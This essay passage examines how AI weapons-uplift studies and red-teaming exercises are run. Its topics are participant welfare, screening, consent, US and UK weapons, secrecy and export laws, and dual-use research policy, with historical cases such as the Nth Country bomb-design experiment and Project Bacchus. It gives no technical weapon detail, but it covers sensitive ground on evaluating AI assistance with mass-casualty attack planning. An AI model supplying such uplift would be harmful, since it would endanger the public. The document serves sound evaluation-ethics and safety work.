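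Paid red-teamers do this work for much longer than study participants. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China, most of them men in their twenties. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, and one interviewee said staff had to look after their own mental health. People who labelled violent or pornographic images and video were the worst affected. A two-day written exercise involves far less exposure, so these interviews are better evidence of employers' neglect than of how often planners would become ill.

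Much of the evidence Pendse and colleagues cite about red-teamers' symptoms comes from *AURA* (2024), for which Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed and interviewed content moderators, data labellers and red-teamers. The reported problems include poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (lasting guilt or shame over acts that violate one's values). But workers who volunteer to talk about well-being may not be typical, and red-teamers in a study by the AI developer Anthropic felt positively about their tasks.

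Participants may feel guilt or stress even when they know an attack is imaginary. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, but less when she communicated only by text. Writing a technical plan involves no victim who responds, so it may cause even less stress. Role-play could increase the stress. Gupta and colleagues, for example, gave each participant about a page on a fictional attacker's life, radicalisation and motives, and had them write in the first person.

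Both groups in an uplift study get the same story, so removing it should not affect the comparison between them. The plans might be less realistic without the story, but a study of technical knowledge could probably do without it. If the team keeps the role-play, it can borrow what actors call de-roling, which means deliberately marking the end of a part and returning to being themselves. Participants might use a separate account for the exercise, move to another room afterwards, and talk about how it felt.

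### Suspicion and stored records

An attack plan that looks realistic to graders also looks realistic to police. The plans in the Amazon study used the first person and future tense, and facilitators removed passages that revealed the use of AI. This kept graders from knowing which group had written each plan, but it also removed a sign that the plan came from an experiment. The team could label every stored plan as research and hide the label only from the graders.

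Search histories create a similar problem, especially for the control group, which relies entirely on searches. Participants should work only on the study's devices and accounts and take nothing home. Otherwise, a family member, an employer or a border officer inspecting a laptop could find material that the participant has promised not to explain. Some weapons and secrecy laws may apply to the files regardless of why someone has them.

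The risk to participants' future work and travel is more speculative. A student who later applies for a government job may have to tell an investigator about the study, and the secrecy agreement should allow this. The agreement might stop a young biologist from discussing what she learned with foreign colleagues. Recruits can't weigh these restrictions unless the team explains what they cover and when they end.

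Records of participants' conversations remain after the sessions end. In the Amazon study, participants produced 6,829 conversations with the model, containing 27,766 prompts and responses. The registration survey also asked about citizenship, age and military affiliation. Anyone who obtained both sets of records and could link them would know who had asked what. The team can store names separately and set a date for destroying the key that links them to the conversations, but it should not promise absolute confidentiality, because a court may order it to hand over records.

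Gupta and colleagues do not mention ethics review, consent terms, background checks or support for distressed participants. Amazon may have arranged all of these, but readers cannot judge how well it protected the 527 people who took part.

### Screening people in and out

Researchers screen applicants partly to protect people the task could harm. Kim and colleagues gave applicants a questionnaire about trauma symptoms, excluded seven who showed warning signs such as disturbed sleep, and gave those seven information about counselling. They lost a small payment, but taking part could foreseeably have harmed them.

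Screening out people who might misuse the knowledge is difficult. A background check can reveal a false identity or a conviction for violence, but it finds nothing on someone who has never been caught. An interviewer may notice open hostility or an odd interest in the weapon, but a calm liar will probably pass. Gryphon Scientific's study with OpenAI combined five screening measures, which is sensible because each one misses different people.

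Screening for a rare danger also produces many false alarms. Suppose one in every 1,000 applicants is dangerous, and an interview catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Among 2,000 applicants, roughly the number who registered for the Amazon study, the interviewer would flag about two dangerous people and 100 harmless ones. These rates are invented, and a real interview may well do worse. A flag can justify turning someone away, since they have no right to join the study, but it is very weak evidence that they are a threat.

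Asking applicants directly about violent ideas can penalise them for answering honestly. Many harmless people have unwanted violent thoughts, and an applicant who admits to them may be less worrying than one who has learned to deny them. Asking about threats, plans and past behaviour is fairer. Excluding people by nationality is cruder still, and a team should do it only if a law or the source of the material requires it.

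Applicants give up privacy during screening, before they have gained anything from the study. The team should tell them which records it will check, who will see the results and when it will delete them. Before the interview, it should also tell them what kind of answer would lead it to contact the police. Rejected applicants need only a neutral explanation, since telling a harmless student that she seemed dangerous could do lasting damage.

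### Deceiving participants about the purpose

Some researchers might prefer to hide the purpose of the study, because people who know they are testing whether AI helps with mass murder may hold back out of conscience or try unusually hard to expose the model as dangerous. Deception could also protect the public, since a participant who mistakes a weapons question for an ordinary engineering puzzle leaves without knowing that the answer could be used in a weapon.

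That protection is fragile. Under the rule, researchers should give participants the missing information afterwards whenever appropriate. If they do, participants learn the significance of what they know when it is too late to refuse the task. If they don't, participants remain deceived and have no reason to be careful, so they might keep their notes or discuss the puzzle online.

An IRB may approve a consent process that leaves out or changes some elements only if the study involves no more than minimal risk, the research would be impracticable without the change, and the change does not harm participants' rights and welfare. The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that the regulations make no provision for deception in riskier studies. A two-day attack-planning exercise is hard to describe as minimal-risk. Even in a lower-risk study, a board that alters the elements must still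 require researchers to tell participants what a reasonable person would want to know, and almost anyone would want to know that they were helping to plan a mass-casualty attack. The board could waive consent entirely under the same conditions, but it would then have to conclude that involving people in weapons work without their knowledge does not harm their rights.

Hiding the name of the AI system is much easier to justify. The Amazon team gave its model an alias, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same practice in a small trial that compared a new model with a rival's. Participants could not favour a company they liked or tell anyone which model had been more useful. Hiding the name did not change the risks they took, and a team can tell participants that it is withholding the name.

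### A consent form for a two-day exercise

Suppose a university recruits 60 adults to plan a fictional attack over a weekend, for six hours on Saturday and four on Sunday. Half will use an AI system and half only the internet. The consent form, which participants would receive after vetting, would have to cover at least these points:

- An opening summary explains that participants will plan a mass killing in writing, that some people find this disturbing, and that they must keep technical details secret afterwards.
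- The study compares people with and without AI. A computer assigns the groups, and the team will not reveal the name of the AI system.
- Participants will learn the type of weapon before they sign. They will not buy, build or test anything, and the task includes no graphic images.
- Possible harms include upset, poor sleep and suspicion from others. A counsellor is present on both days, the team telephones after a week and again after a month, and the university pays for six further sessions if someone needs them.
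- Participants work only on the university's laptops. The form names everyone who may read the plans and logs, gives the dates on which the team will destroy them and the vetting records, and explains that a court could order disclosure before then.
- Anyone may leave at any time, including overnight, and receives full pay. They return all materials and decide whether the team may use their unfinished plan.
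- The team may remove someone who threatens others, copies files or becomes seriously distressed. The form explains when it would contact the police.
- The secrecy agreement lists the technical subjects it covers and its end date. It never prevents a participant from speaking to a therapist, doctor, lawyer, the IRB, the police or an official conducting a security check.
- Participants can take complaints to the IRB or to a vetted expert outside the research team. They receive a copy of the signed form and a letter, with a telephone number, that confirms they took part in approved research.

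## Weapons, secrecy and export laws that limit the study design

A team has to check its task against weapons, secrecy and export laws before anyone starts work, even if participants have signed consent forms and an IRB has approved the study.

Under most weapons laws, guilt depends on what a person intends or knows, because a vaccine researcher and a murderer might own the same flask of bacteria or the same page of notes. This leaves room for genuine research, especially research done only on paper. Nuclear secrecy and export controls leave much less room, because they cover certain information regardless of why someone has it.

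### Biological and chemical weapons

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". The convention does not list banned agents, so a state can hold a deadly pathogen to test vaccines, but not far more of it than the tests require.

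The article separately bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for peaceful or protective work. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a replica of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agents, to understand the threat. Officials disagreed about whether this broke the treaty. A study in which participants built a device would raise the same dispute, even if the device contained nothing dangerous. A written plan probably would not, since it involves neither an agent nor a device.

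The Convention binds states, which must pass laws for the people under their control. In the United States, federal law (18 USC 175) makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison. The definition of "for use as a weapon" excludes protective work, bona fide research and other peaceful purposes.

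Section 175 also contains a lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years in prison, for which prosecutors don't have to prove any plan to use a weapon. They need only show that someone knowingly possessed an agent of a type or quantity that a peaceful purpose did not reasonably justify in the circumstances. Even a well-meaning team that gave novices a dangerous pathogen would therefore have to justify the choice of pathogen, the amount and the people handling it.

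The chemical weapons statute, 18 USC 229, similarly does not treat a toxic chemical as a weapon if the person intends it for a permitted purpose, such as research or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The statute also forbids knowingly helping or inducing anyone else to break it. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply section 229 to a woman who had used chemicals in a feud with a romantic rival, because Congress had not clearly meant to cover purely local crimes. The decision is little help to researchers who study mass killing, which Congress plainly meant to cover.

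Both statutes also cover attempts and conspiracies. An attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, and a conspiracy requires an agreement to commit it. Sixty participants who agree to write a fictional attack plan together for graders have not agreed to attack anyone. If one participant secretly means to carry out his plan, he may be guilty of an attempt once he starts preparing. The researchers would share his guilt only if they knowingly helped him.

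A study that includes laboratory work faces stricter rules. Even for peaceful projects, the Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register before they work with certain pathogens and toxins, and the government checks the people who will have access to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the United States has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond that programme.

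Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that legal constraints push researchers towards proxy tasks like those in recent laboratory trials. The statutes allow bona fide research with dangerous agents, but a team would have to persuade a prosecutor, an insurer and its own lawyers that teaching novices to handle a weapons agent was reasonable, and few institutions would try. The law restricts writing much less. As a result, researchers can study a whole attack on paper or part of the skill in a laboratory, but they can almost never test that skill with an actual weapon.

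### Teaching people to make weapons

A 1999 federal law, 18 USC 842(p), makes it a crime to teach the making or use of an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to teach or inform a particular person while knowing that they intend to use the information for such a crime. The maximum sentence for either offence is 20 years in prison.

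A research team distributes information when it hands out a briefing pack or a sample plan, and arguably when it gives people a model without safeguards. These acts are crimes only if the team has the required intent or knowledge. The same applies to publishing a paper, and researchers rarely know what any one reader intends.

The offence based on knowledge matters more in practice, because screening can reveal a participant's plans to the team. Suppose an applicant tells an interviewer that he wants to learn how to kill his former colleagues. If the team lets him take part and gives him relevant material, it can no longer claim that it did not know. A screening flag that only raises suspicion is far from knowledge of a criminal plan, and will usually be a false alarm.

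Screening participants is safer than asking them no questions, both legally and ethically, provided that the team acts on what it finds. American courts treat a person who deliberately avoids confirming a strong suspicion as if he knew the truth. The team should also decide in advance who can stop a session, since a participant might reveal halfway through that he intends a real attack.

### Possessing information in the United Kingdom

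Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, to possess a document containing such information, or to view one online. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the person meant to help a terrorist.

In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords narrowed the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, which excludes everyday material such as a train timetable. A realistic attack plan would call for an explanation, and so might the search records of a control group that had spent two days looking for weapons information.

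Researchers' main protection is the defence of reasonable excuse. Since 2019, the Act has expressly counted academic research and journalists' work as reasonable excuses. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But the excuse must be objectively reasonable. In *R v G*, the Lords rejected the excuse of one defendant who had collected the material to annoy prison staff.

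The defence applies less clearly to participants and to company studies. A student who attends a weekend exercise for the fee may not be carrying out academic research, and a developer's confidential product test may not be academic either. The listed excuses are only examples, so the student and the developer could both argue that taking part in a properly supervised safety study was reasonable. A protocol, an ethics approval and a letter naming the participant would support that argument. The student's case would be much weaker if she took a copy of her plan home and kept it.

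Researchers with a good legal defence may still be arrested. In 2008, police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a University of Nottingham postgraduate who had obtained an al-Qaeda manual for his research, and released him without charge after about a week. A British team would be wise to tell the police about a study before it begins.

Section 6 of the United Kingdom's Terrorism Act 2006 is similar to the American ban on knowing instruction. It covers anyone who trains a person in certain skills, including handling noxious substances, knowing that the person intends to use those skills for terrorism. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 is the greater concern for honest researchers, because it can apply even when nobody in the study intends harm.

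### Why nuclear studies differ

Most classified information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it, but under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment it is produced. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material for them, or on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on who produced the data, so on the government's reading, a private person who works out a design detail from library books has produced a secret that he may not be allowed to share.

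The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s needed security clearances even though they were asked to design a bomb from open sources. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) recall in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that someone suggested labeling their briefing "Unclassified-Restricted Data", because its sources were unclassified but the briefing was legally Secret. The government has since released a copy of the report, but most of the technical discussion is still blank, with the Atomic Energy Act cited as the reason.

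Courts have not settled how far the Act can bind private citizens. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

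The penalty for disclosing Restricted Data depends on intent. It is heaviest for a person who means to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and lighter for one who only has reason to believe the data will be used that way. The data remains restricted whatever the person's intent, and the government can ask a court to stop its release without accusing anyone of a crime.

The Atomic Energy Act makes it almost impossible for a university or company to run an ordinary uplift study of nuclear weapon design alone. Its definition of Restricted Data covers all data on the subject, whatever their origin, so it would seem to include a design detail that an AI system worked out. A conversation log could then contain Restricted Data even if everyone involved had used only public material. Graders would need clearances to judge the plans properly, and their marks could be secret too, because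 marking an answer correct reveals information the government wants to protect.

A team could limit a nuclear task to parts of planning that involve no design or production information. That would keep the study within the law, but a finding of no uplift would not show whether AI helps with the physics that the team left out. Studying the physics requires a government partner with cleared staff and secure premises, and outsiders will then see little of the evidence.

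### Exports that never leave the room

Export controls cover information as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Talking to someone or letting them read a screen can count as a release. Permanent residents of the United States and people with refugee status or asylum there are not considered foreign persons.

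In these regulations, "technology" includes information required to develop or produce certain pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment. If a university's briefing pack for the weekend exercise contained unpublished information of this kind, giving it to a biology student on a visa might require a licence, depending on her nationality and the item. The State Department has similar rules for military technology, which cover some chemical and biological agents.

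Unlike most of the weapons statutes, these export rules can make a team liable even if it meant no harm and did not know the rules existed. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, but the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without proving any intent.

Two exclusions protect most academic work. The regulations do not apply to published information, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. They also do not apply to information that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Research counts as fundamental only if scientists ordinarily share results of that kind and the researchers have not accepted secrecy restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

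An attack-planning study fits these exclusions badly. Its final scores may be publishable, but the team intends to keep the plans secret under an agreement that protects the public from a leak, so any controlled technology in them falls outside the exclusion for fundamental research. Publishing the plans would restore that legal protection but recklessly endanger the public.

The exclusion for published information also applies differently to the two groups. A control participant who reads open websites mostly uses information the regulations don't cover. An AI system might combine public facts into an instruction that nobody has published, and it is unclear whether that instruction would still count as published information. A cautious lawyer might therefore want to keep foreign nationals out of the AI group.

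Excluding foreign participants from only one group would ruin the comparison, so if the team must exclude people, it should do so before a computer assigns the groups. The study would still lose many of the foreign students who fill American science departments, and its result would apply to a narrower population. The team would do better to have an export-control specialist first check the materials and a sample of the model's answers, and then to remove any controlled information that the study doesn't need. It may then have no reason to ask about nationality.

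The United Kingdom has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. But a researcher there may need a licence to share information within the country if she knows that someone will use it for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

### US policy on dual-use research

American researchers must also follow government policies on dual-use biology. These policies are mostly conditions on federal funding, and they have changed repeatedly since 2024.

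In May 2024 the White House issued a policy on dual-use research of concern and on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that it vastly expanded the number of agents, toxins and types of experiment that needed review. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order required officials to revise or replace the policy and suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. This research makes a biological agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it to spread. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave instructions in June for ending or suspending such projects.

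The U.S. Government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven possible outcomes and the potential for serious harm to society. A single independent federal body must review projects that might meet the definition before they can receive money. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

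The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research does not cover a study done only on paper, because the ban applies to research *with* a biological agent and a written plan contains none. The policy never mentions planning exercises, but it does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use it to design novel agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person "of concern". It would be strange to treat a novice's written answers more strictly than a working computer design. However, a team could turn an exempt exercise into prohibited research if it checked a plan's feasibility by having a professional laboratory create or modify the agent.

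Some of the policy's other provisions could still affect paper studies. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funds must evaluate all their life sciences research against the definitions, including work that a private company pays for. A university might have to record why its study of biology questions falls outside those definitions. The rules on international research can also apply to studies that involve no biological agent. If a planning study counts as life sciences research, the federal government cannot fund it in a country of concern, and studies in countries with weak oversight may need a risk assessment first.

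Unlike the Common Rule, the policy treats the spread of dangerous information as a risk in its own right. Its definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, and scientists must consider informational risks when they classify their work. But for American projects, these risks count only if the research involves a biological agent. The policy therefore doesn't cover a study whose only danger lies in the documents it produces, though no other federal research policy mentions that danger.

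AI developers who fund their own studies face even fewer restrictions. The U.S. Government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop dangerous research at all American institutions. For now, it only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, though those that refuse may find it harder to get federal grants and contracts later.

Much of the system was still unfinished in late November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from 28 July, gave agencies 120 days from the policy's release, until 17 November, to publish their guidance. A week after the deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for that guidance. The projects NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remain on hold until it sets its own requirements.

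A separate policy on synthetic DNA, dated 5 November 2026, requires recipients of federal life sciences funds to buy from suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence ordered. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH has set deadlines of 13 July 2027 for DNA and 11 October 2027 for the machines that make it. The policy does not affect a paper study, because it orders nothing, but a federally funded laboratory trial may have to comply even if its task is harmless. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI model developers.

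## The Nth Country Experiment, 1964 to 1967: physicists asked to design a nuclear bomb

In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, asked two newly qualified physicists to design a nuclear explosive from published information. A third joined them the following year. The study ran under the nuclear secrecy rules. The laboratory designed nuclear weapons for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of them, so its staff knew the answers and had to avoid giving them away.

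In the 1950s, intelligence analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France tested one in 1960, they began to speak of an "Nth country problem" because nobody knew how many more would follow, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Livermore wanted to know how far secrecy about weapon design would hold such countries back.

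### The physicists and their rules

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes how Livermore staffed the project. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in other areas of physics, worked on the design half-time. Robert Selden, an army officer with a doctorate in low-temperature physics, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The three spent about three person-years on the project in total.

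Livermore wanted people who knew little about nuclear weapons. When Selden applied for his post, he tried to impress the interviewer with all the nuclear physics he knew, and thought it strange that nobody minded how little that was. He understood why only after he arrived and heard about the experiment. Livermore's written rules did not cover consent, withdrawal or the participants' welfare, and the Common Rule did not yet exist.

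The physicists received six rules in a memorandum from A. J. Hudgins, their only contact for the project. The first set the goal of finding out whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no classified information. The explosion had to be "militarily significant". Hudgins did not define this with a figure, but asked them to imagine a small nation that wanted a few such weapons to strengthen its hand in foreign affairs.

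The other rules controlled what the physicists could learn and from whom:

- All communication about the substance of the work went through a committee in writing, so that its members could not influence the design in a casual or unrecorded way.
- The physicists could use any unclassified source, but they had to be able to identify each one and keep a written record of their progress.
- They could ask for help with calculations and literature searches, but had to define each problem themselves.
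- They had to protect their notebooks as classified documents.
- They could assume that someone would be able to make any part they specified, which removed manufacturing from the test.

Producing the nuclear material also lay outside their task, although a cost estimate in the summary report treats it as the largest expense.

### How the laboratory answered questions

A real country would have had its own laboratories, so Livermore's staff stood in for them. When the physicists wanted an experiment or a calculation, they wrote down exactly what they needed. W. J. Frank, a weapons designer who edited the summary report, coordinated the written exchange with the specialists. At least some of the experiments were hypothetical, and the staff told the physicists what would have happened. The answers could draw only on information and techniques in the open literature. The physicists received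 the results of calculations but not the computer codes.

The staff also tried never to volunteer information. Frank compared the committee to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way. In the account of the briefings by Dobson and colleagues, Frank explained that communicating in writing also prevented leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

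These controls probably slowed the physicists down. They knew their questions went to senior weapons scientists, and early on they delayed or dropped some requests for fear of looking foolish. Later they spent a lot of time wording them. Frank thought they also suffered from having no colleagues to argue with about their ideas. On the other hand, the replies came from some of the most experienced weapons scientists in the world. A small country's new laboratory would have had to work out the same answers itself, and would have got some of them wrong.

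Isolation was hard to maintain inside a weapons laboratory. Dobson and Selden wrote an appendix listing every possible leak they could remember, including the buildings they had entered and what they saw on open days. They had speculated about a paperweight on a colleague's desk but did not dare ask what it was. A secretary once rushed around collecting seminar notices that someone had distributed before the subject was declassified, and the physicists could tell from the commotion that the subject mattered. Selden once left his office when he heard a colleague next door start to explain a problem at a blackboard. The colleague later told him that listening would probably have disqualified him from the experiment.

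Dobson observed that most of the remarks they had overheard were informative only because the speakers knew how weapons worked. The same problem arises whenever experts supervise a study like this, since participants can infer even from a refusal to answer that a question is important. Dobson and Selden believed that none of the leaks had helped them much, but people often cannot tell where an idea came from.

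### Secret work from public sources

Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden held Q clearances, which normally give access to secret nuclear weapons data, only because the Atomic Energy Act made their own design secret as they produced it. They had to avoid all other secret information.

Dobson and Selden toured government agencies in 1967 and 1968 to present their work. Audiences at the CIA, the State Department and the weapons laboratories needed clearances to hear it, and some of them knew far more about bombs than the speakers did. The committee was still questioning the two men about their design and didn't want them to learn other secrets, so Frank warned listeners that their questions must not reveal or imply anything classified. The laboratory first talked openly with the two physicists in September 1968, and then showed them its museum and the Nevada Test Site.

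Livermore controlled the reports just as carefully. It printed 109 numbered copies of the 1969 account of the briefings and kept 77 of them. The copy sent to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy has a cover sheet that each reader had to initial and date. The only unclassified facts were that Livermore had run the experiment with unclassified sources and that the experiment had succeeded.

The Energy Department still withholds the physicists' four-page bibliography, even though anyone could have read the publications on it. The list would show which of thousands of publications had been useful to people designing a bomb. A modern team has the same reason to guard a control group's search history, even if every page in it is public.

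### Whether the design would have worked

The physicists submitted their final design in September 1966, and Livermore tested it on paper in April 1967. The committee celebrated with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

The usual account is that the design would have worked. Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, wrote that three researchers "with no nuclear knowledge" had shown that they could design a working atom bomb, but Dobson had studied some nuclear physics for his thesis and Selden had taken a one-semester course in it. Press accounts relied mainly on the participants for evidence of the outcome. Dobson recalled Frank telling him after the last briefing that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

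Alex Wellerstein, who writes about nuclear secrecy, disputes the usual account in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012). He points out that the government has removed the passages that would show whether the design worked. The surviving parts of the laboratory's critique, by the Livermore physicists F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, are mostly unfavourable. Eby and Germain used codes that the designers did not have, and their calculations disagreed with two of the designers' figures. They also concluded that "confidence in the expected yield [the size of the explosion] is unwarranted".

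The critique doesn't prove that the bomb would have failed. A designer can misjudge the size of an explosion and still produce a large one, and Eby and Germain assessed only one component in an early version of the final design. Wellerstein suspects a yield of no more than a few kilotons, if any, but calls this a hunch. His guess may not be far from what Dobson remembered, since the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons and "the same order of magnitude" could mean anything from about 5 to 50.

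Dobson's recollection also seems to conflict with the written record. The National Security Archive, drawing on press interviews, reports that he and Selden did not learn whether their design could work until after their final briefing. But both Livermore reports state that the laboratory gave them test results in 1967. Perhaps the laboratory gave them measurements without telling them whether the design could work. The Energy Department has removed those results, so outsiders cannot tell.

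Wellerstein went further in 2012 and wrote that there was no evidence of success at all. Documents that the Archive published in 2025 make that claim hard to maintain. In the 1969 report, Frank stated that the experiment had been successful, and a State Department official who had attended a briefing called the design "workable". These statements show what Livermore believed and told other agencies, but not how large an explosion it expected or what it counted as success, so Wellerstein's complaint about missing evidence is still valid.

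### The limits of one team's result

Livermore studied three people, but they worked as a team and produced one design, so the sample size was one. Even if only one in 20 such teams could design a credible weapon, the first team to try would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. A single success therefore shows that the task is possible, if we trust the judges, but we can learn very little from it about how often other teams would succeed.

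The physicists were also unusually able. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same, because Livermore selected its researchers strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Today's uplift studies mostly concern people with much less training. Wellerstein also notes that the experiment's goal was a weapon that would matter to a government, so it had nothing to do with terrorists.

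Livermore ran only what a modern uplift study would call a control group. With no other group to compare it with, nobody can tell which advantages mattered most. A second team without Livermore's computers, or with less able members, would have helped to separate the value of the published literature from the value of talent and support.

Dobson and Selden thought their most important advantage over the scientists of the 1940s was knowing that a bomb was possible. They also had two decades of later publications to read. But they refused to compare their technical progress with that of the wartime laboratory, which had more people, more experience and a war to motivate its staff.

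The participants' preferences also affected the result. They chose the harder of two well-known kinds of design, partly because it was more interesting, and admitted they could have finished the easier one much sooner. Eby and Germain objected that a government might care more about quick results than interesting physics. If so, the experiment overstated how long a determined country would need.

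A time limit could have reversed the finding. Livermore had planned for one year, but the physicists took about 19 months, until December 1965, to produce their first complete design. If the laboratory had ended the experiment on schedule, it might have concluded that able people could not design a bomb from public information. The rules let the participants decide when they had finished. They repeatedly underestimated how much longer they needed, and later wrote that they would have submitted a less advanced design if they had known how long the work would take.

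The final weakness is that Livermore judged its own experiment and had not defined a militarily significant explosion beforehand. Eby and Germain worked for the laboratory and knew whose work they were judging, although the surviving criticism suggests that they were not trying to flatter anyone. Livermore could have asked Los Alamos, the other American weapons design laboratory, to judge the design against a minimum yield fixed at the start. Los Alamos staff did hear a briefing, but by then the speakers had dropped much of the physics.

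An independent verdict could have been made public without revealing the design. Livermore already treated the experiment's success as unclassified, so Los Alamos could have announced whether it agreed. Outsiders still could not have checked the reasoning, but they would not have had to rely on the sponsor alone.

Declassification has helped only a little. Burr (2003), *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, reports that the Energy Department released part of the summary report in 1995, after the National Security Archive requested it. The 2025 publication added the heavily redacted 1969 report. The Archive has appealed because the department may have withheld details it had already released from the earlier report. But the Archive also accepts that weapon designs deserve special protection, and publishing a bomb design to settle a historical argument would be reckless.

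Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) repeats the boldest version of the story, claiming the experiment showed that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. One success by a highly selected team inside Livermore cannot support that claim. The article also says the Pentagon launched the experiment. The *Guardian* made a similar error in 2003 when it called the experiment an Army project, which Burr corrected at the time.

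### Project Bacchus and its oversight

Livermore kept its design secret but told senior officials about the experiment. The distribution list for the 1967 report included the president's science adviser, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It is unclear whether any of them approved the experiment beforehand. A later Pentagon project had much weaker oversight.

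In Project Bacchus (1999 to 2000), the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had a team build a mock germ-weapons plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment. The team used only harmless substitutes for weapons agents. Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed the plant in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (*New York Times*, 4 September 2001). Officials told them that the Pentagon had not reported the project to the White House and that President Clinton had never been briefed on it. There was no central system for vetting such work. A former senior White House official conceded that someone should have checked whether the projects were effective and consistent with American arms-control promises.

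At a Pentagon press briefing that afternoon, the spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that all of the government's work in this area had gone through legal review, consultation between agencies and briefings for Congress, according to International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001). When a reporter asked how the public could be sure that the research was defensive, she gave a chronology for Project Jefferson, a separate plan to test a vaccine, but no comparable details about the Nevada plant.

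Tucker contradicts part of her account in *Biological Threat Assessment*. He writes that for two decades the United States had described its biological defence work in detailed annual reports to Congress, and that a 1975 White House memorandum had set limits on that work. In the late 1990s the Pentagon and intelligence agencies began secret studies that went beyond those limits, without telling Congress of the change. Clarke may still have been right that some members heard about individual projects, but they would not necessarily have learned that the policy behind those projects had changed.

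Other countries also had reason to care, because members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange annual declarations about their defensive research to show that it is peaceful. The United States had presented its declarations as a model but had left out Project Bacchus and two other secret projects. Tucker argues that the United States would almost certainly have accused Iran of breaking the treaty if Iran had done the same work in secret. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* quotes a European official who feared that other governments would now find it easier to pass off suspicious work as defence.

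Clarke justified the secrecy by saying that hostile countries should learn as little as possible. That is a good reason to keep technical findings secret, but a weak one for not telling the White House. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought such experiments should be open to scientists and the public. After reporters described the secret research to him, he called it "foolish, but not illegal".

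Tucker proposes a compromise that would suit many weapons studies. Governments would declare all their biological defence projects, including classified ones, but leave out details that could help an attacker. They would have to explain why they had done any classified work and why they were withholding information about it. The United States could then have declared the Nevada plant, its purpose and its use of harmless substitutes without revealing how the team built it.

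## The RAND study of 2023: researchers play attackers and write full plans

Livermore had only one team, so it could not compare its physicists with anyone. In 2023 RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ran an attack-planning exercise in which some teams had an AI model and the internet, and a comparison group had only the internet. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* in January 2024.

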